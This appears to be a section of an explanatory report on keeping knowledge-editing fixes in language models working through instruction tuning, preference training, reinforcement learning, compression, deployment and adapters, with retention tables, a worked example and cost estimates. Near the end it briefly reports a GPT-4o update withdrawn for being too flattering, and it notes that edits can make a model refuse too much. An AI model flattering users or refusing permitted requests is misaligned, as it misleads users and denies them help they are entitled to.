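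Safety tests need a separate score for each kind of request, because an average could hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in longer conversations, the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The tests should also include harmless requests, because an edit could make a model refuse too much.

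The fix should come before the final safety tests. Anthropic runs the tests in its system card on the final snapshot of a model unless it states otherwise. If a developer edited the model after such tests, the published results would describe a different model from the one released.

A fix made early can benefit every model built on the same base, if it survives. But editing may make later training less effective. Cheng and colleagues measured how much worse edited models did on new tasks after fine-tuning. The table gives the average performance loss in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. A negative loss means the edited model did better.

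| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.17 (12.72) | 5.19 (8.68) | 5.87 (4.66) |
| Llama-2 | 37.27 (8.05) | 10.81 (15.17) | 5.93 (8.00) |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 (2.87) | 2.07 (9.05) | 8.85 (9.32) |
| Average | 14.69 (18.60) | 6.02 (11.63) | 6.88 (7.50) |

The losses seem to be measured against unedited models that had the same fine-tuning. They must be relative to the score, not in percentage points, because the paper also lists a "loss" of −207% for Llama-2 before any fine-tuning, and two scores out of 100 can't differ by 207 points.

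The averages are a poor guide to any one project. With full fine-tuning, editing lowered Llama-2's score by more than a third but did not lower GPT-2 XL's, and all three standard deviations in the bottom row are larger than the averages. Cheng and colleagues write that edited models performed comparably to unedited ones after fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama-2 result. They found that MEMIT generally interfered less with later tasks than AlphaEdit did, and that MEMIT edits decayed less.

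A developer who releases only the finished assistant should make the fix after the last training stage and before the final safety tests. A developer who also publishes the base model should fix that model too, and expect to fix the assistant again. Whether to fix before or after compression depends on the compression method.

### A check at each stage

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) groups the causes of hallucination and their remedies by whether they involve data, training or inference. A release team can use a similar division to decide where to look for lost fixes.

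In a quick check, the developer asks the current model the repaired questions and their paraphrases, and compares the answers with the record made at the time of the fix. A full check adds questions about untouched facts, the internal measurements, and a comparison with the unfixed copy that had the same later training. Retention in the table is measured against the fixes that worked at the start.

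| Stage | What changes | Test to run | What triggers action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Weights or an adapter, and the prompt format | Quick check with plain and chat prompts | Retention below 90% | Retrain with the repaired facts in the data, or redo the fix after the last stage |
| Preference training | Which answers the model favours, and how readily it refuses | Quick check, with a follow-up question after each refusal | Retention below 90%, or the old error back in more than 2% of fixes | Correct the preference pairs or the reference model, then retrain |
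| Reinforcement learning | Reasoning before the answer, and possibly the subjects' keys | Quick check on complete answers, several per question | Retention below 90%, or answers that also contain the old error | Redo the lost fixes on the final weights |
| Compression | Precision or number of weights | Quick check before and after | A loss larger than chance would explain | Choose a milder or different method, or redo the fix |
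| Deployment | System prompt, search tools and answer settings | Quick check through the product itself | More errors than without the product's settings | Change the settings and leave the weights alone |
| Each later update | Any of the above | Quick check against the version in use, covering all fixes so far | Retention below 90%, or more old errors than in the version in use | Hold the update back and redo the lost fixes |
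| Each outside adapter | Added weights that the developer may never see | Quick check with and without the adapter | Retention below 90% | Retrain the adapter with the repaired facts, or accept the loss if its users won't need them |

The 90% and 2% thresholds are judgments, and no experiment supports those exact values. A fix for a drug dose needs a stricter rule that triggers action after a single failure. Direct tests on edits support the advice on instruction tuning and compression, but the advice on preference training and on reinforcement learning for other purposes is inferred.

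Even where direct evidence exists, a developer still has to test the fix after fine-tuning, because the loss can vary widely between models. Cheng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning cut the efficacy of ZsRE edits by an average of 4.5% in GPT-J and 74.4% in Llama-2.

Before acting on a poor result, the developer should repeat the test on the previous checkpoint. If that checkpoint no longer gets its earlier score, the test is probably at fault. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

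### One model through every stage

A hypothetical company plans to publish a base model and build an assistant from it. It tries to correct 1,000 wrong answers in the base model, and 900 of the fixes work. The table shows what happens to those 900.

| Step | Working before | Working after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 900 | 720 | Retrain |
| Instruction tuning with the repaired facts in the data | 900 | 864 | Continue |
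| Preference training | 864 | 846 | Accept for now |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 846 | 792 | Redo the lost fixes |
| New edits to the 108 lost facts | 792 | 882 | Re-test the whole model |
| Compression to 4 bits | 882 | 794 | Try another method |
| A different 4-bit method | 882 | 873 | Continue |
| Deployment with a search tool | 873 | 870 | Accept |
| Update for shorter answers | 870 | 807 | Hold back and repair |
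| A law firm's adapter on the version in use | 870 | 765 | Accept |

After the first tuning run, 80% of the fixes still work. The company can afford to repeat the run, so it adds the repaired facts to the training data and tunes again, after which 96% of the fixes still work.

Preference training then preserves 98% of the fixes still working, and reinforcement learning preserves 94% of those that remain. Neither loss looks serious alone, but only 792 of the original 900 fixes, or 88%, still work. The company would have missed the cumulative loss if it had compared each stage only with the one before, so the threshold has to apply to the original list.

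The company repairs the losses after reinforcement learning, since earlier fixes would have had to survive another stage. It edits only the lost facts because each unnecessary edit risks more side effects. The new edits restore 95 of the 108 lost facts but break five working ones, for a net gain of 90. The company then re-tests refusals, safety and general ability, and would discard the new edits if any of these had become clearly worse.

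In deployment, three answers go wrong because the search tool returns outdated pages. The fixes still work in the model, so another edit wouldn't help. The company can block those pages or accept the three errors.

Months later, the update for shorter answers lowers retention to just under 90%. The previous version is still running, so the company can hold the update back while it repairs the 63 lost fixes. Companies also withdraw updates after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it acknowledged was too flattering, according to Infobae.

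The law firm's adapter loses 105 fixes, but only 40 of the 900 facts concern law, and the fixes for 39 of those still work. The firm uses the adapter only for legal questions, so it can reasonably accept the loss. If the firm later gave the adapter to its travel desk, it would need to check the fixes again.

### What a check costs

A quick check of 900 fixes, with four wordings of each fact, produces 3,600 answers. A full check might add 900 questions about consequences and 2,000 about untouched facts. That makes 6,500 questions for each of the four checkpoints, or 26,000 answers in all.

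Grading the answers is cheap. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If the grader reads 300 tokens and writes 200 for each answer, grading costs about $9 for the quick check and about $68 for the full check. With a model that costs four times as much, grading the full check would cost about $270. These figures exclude the cost of generating the answers and having people check a sample of the grades.

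Training the unfixed copy takes the most resources in a full check. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, a control for all of post-training would take about nine more days on the same hardware. Editing a hundred facts takes far less computation. Cheng and colleagues warn that re-editing after every adaptation step may take a lot of resources, but they give no figures. Re-testing refusals and safety after each round of edits probably takes more work than the editing itself, especially where people do the testing.

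Given these costs, it is better to run a quick check after every stage and redo the fix once, after the last stage. The unfixed copy is most useful the first time a developer uses a training recipe, because the result can guide later projects. After that, training another unfixed copy is worthwhile only when the recipe changes or the fix loses some of its benefit for no obvious reason.

A developer can estimate the harm from a lost fix by counting the wrong answers users will get before the next update. If users ask about each of the 63 facts lost in the update 200 times a month, and the next update is three months away, they will get 63 × 200 × 3 = 37,800 wrong answers. If the questions are rare and wrong answers would do little harm, the developer might wait until the next update to redo the fix.

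### Who can run the checks

The developer has the weights, the unfixed checkpoint and the list of repaired facts, so it can run every check in the procedure. Someone who downloads the model usually has only the released weights. They can test their own questions with and without an adapter, but they can't tell which facts the developer repaired, so they may not notice when an old error returns.

Customers who use a model through a developer's service have even less access. All eight models that TecAdmin lists for 9 to 18 November 2026 are available only this way. These customers can ask the questions whose answers the fix corrected, if they know them, but can't measure internal vectors or train an unfixed copy. They also can't count on keeping an old version. Anthropic, for instance, guarantees Claude Fable 5.2 only until 9 November 2027.

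For outside users to run a quick check, the model's documentation would have to include:

- each repaired question, with the intended answer, its source and the date of that source
- the wordings on which the fix works and those on which it fails
- the answer settings, the grading rule and the retention rate at release.

Anyone fine-tuning the model who wants to protect the fixes also needs to know the editing method, the edited layers and the training stages that came after the fix. A full check requires the unfixed checkpoint too, or the weight difference between it and the fixed one.

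If the developer publishes the complete list, tuners could train on every wording in it, so the developer should keep some paraphrases private. A published list of corrections can also spread the original errors, such as a model's false accusation against a real person.

The developer could avoid both problems by testing adapters itself. A tuner would upload an adapter and learn how many fixes still worked in each subject, without seeing the questions. If the developer shared the list in confidence with cloud companies that tune models for customers, they could run the same test after each training job. The tuner could then ask the developer for only the lost fixes in subjects that matter for the adapter's purpose.
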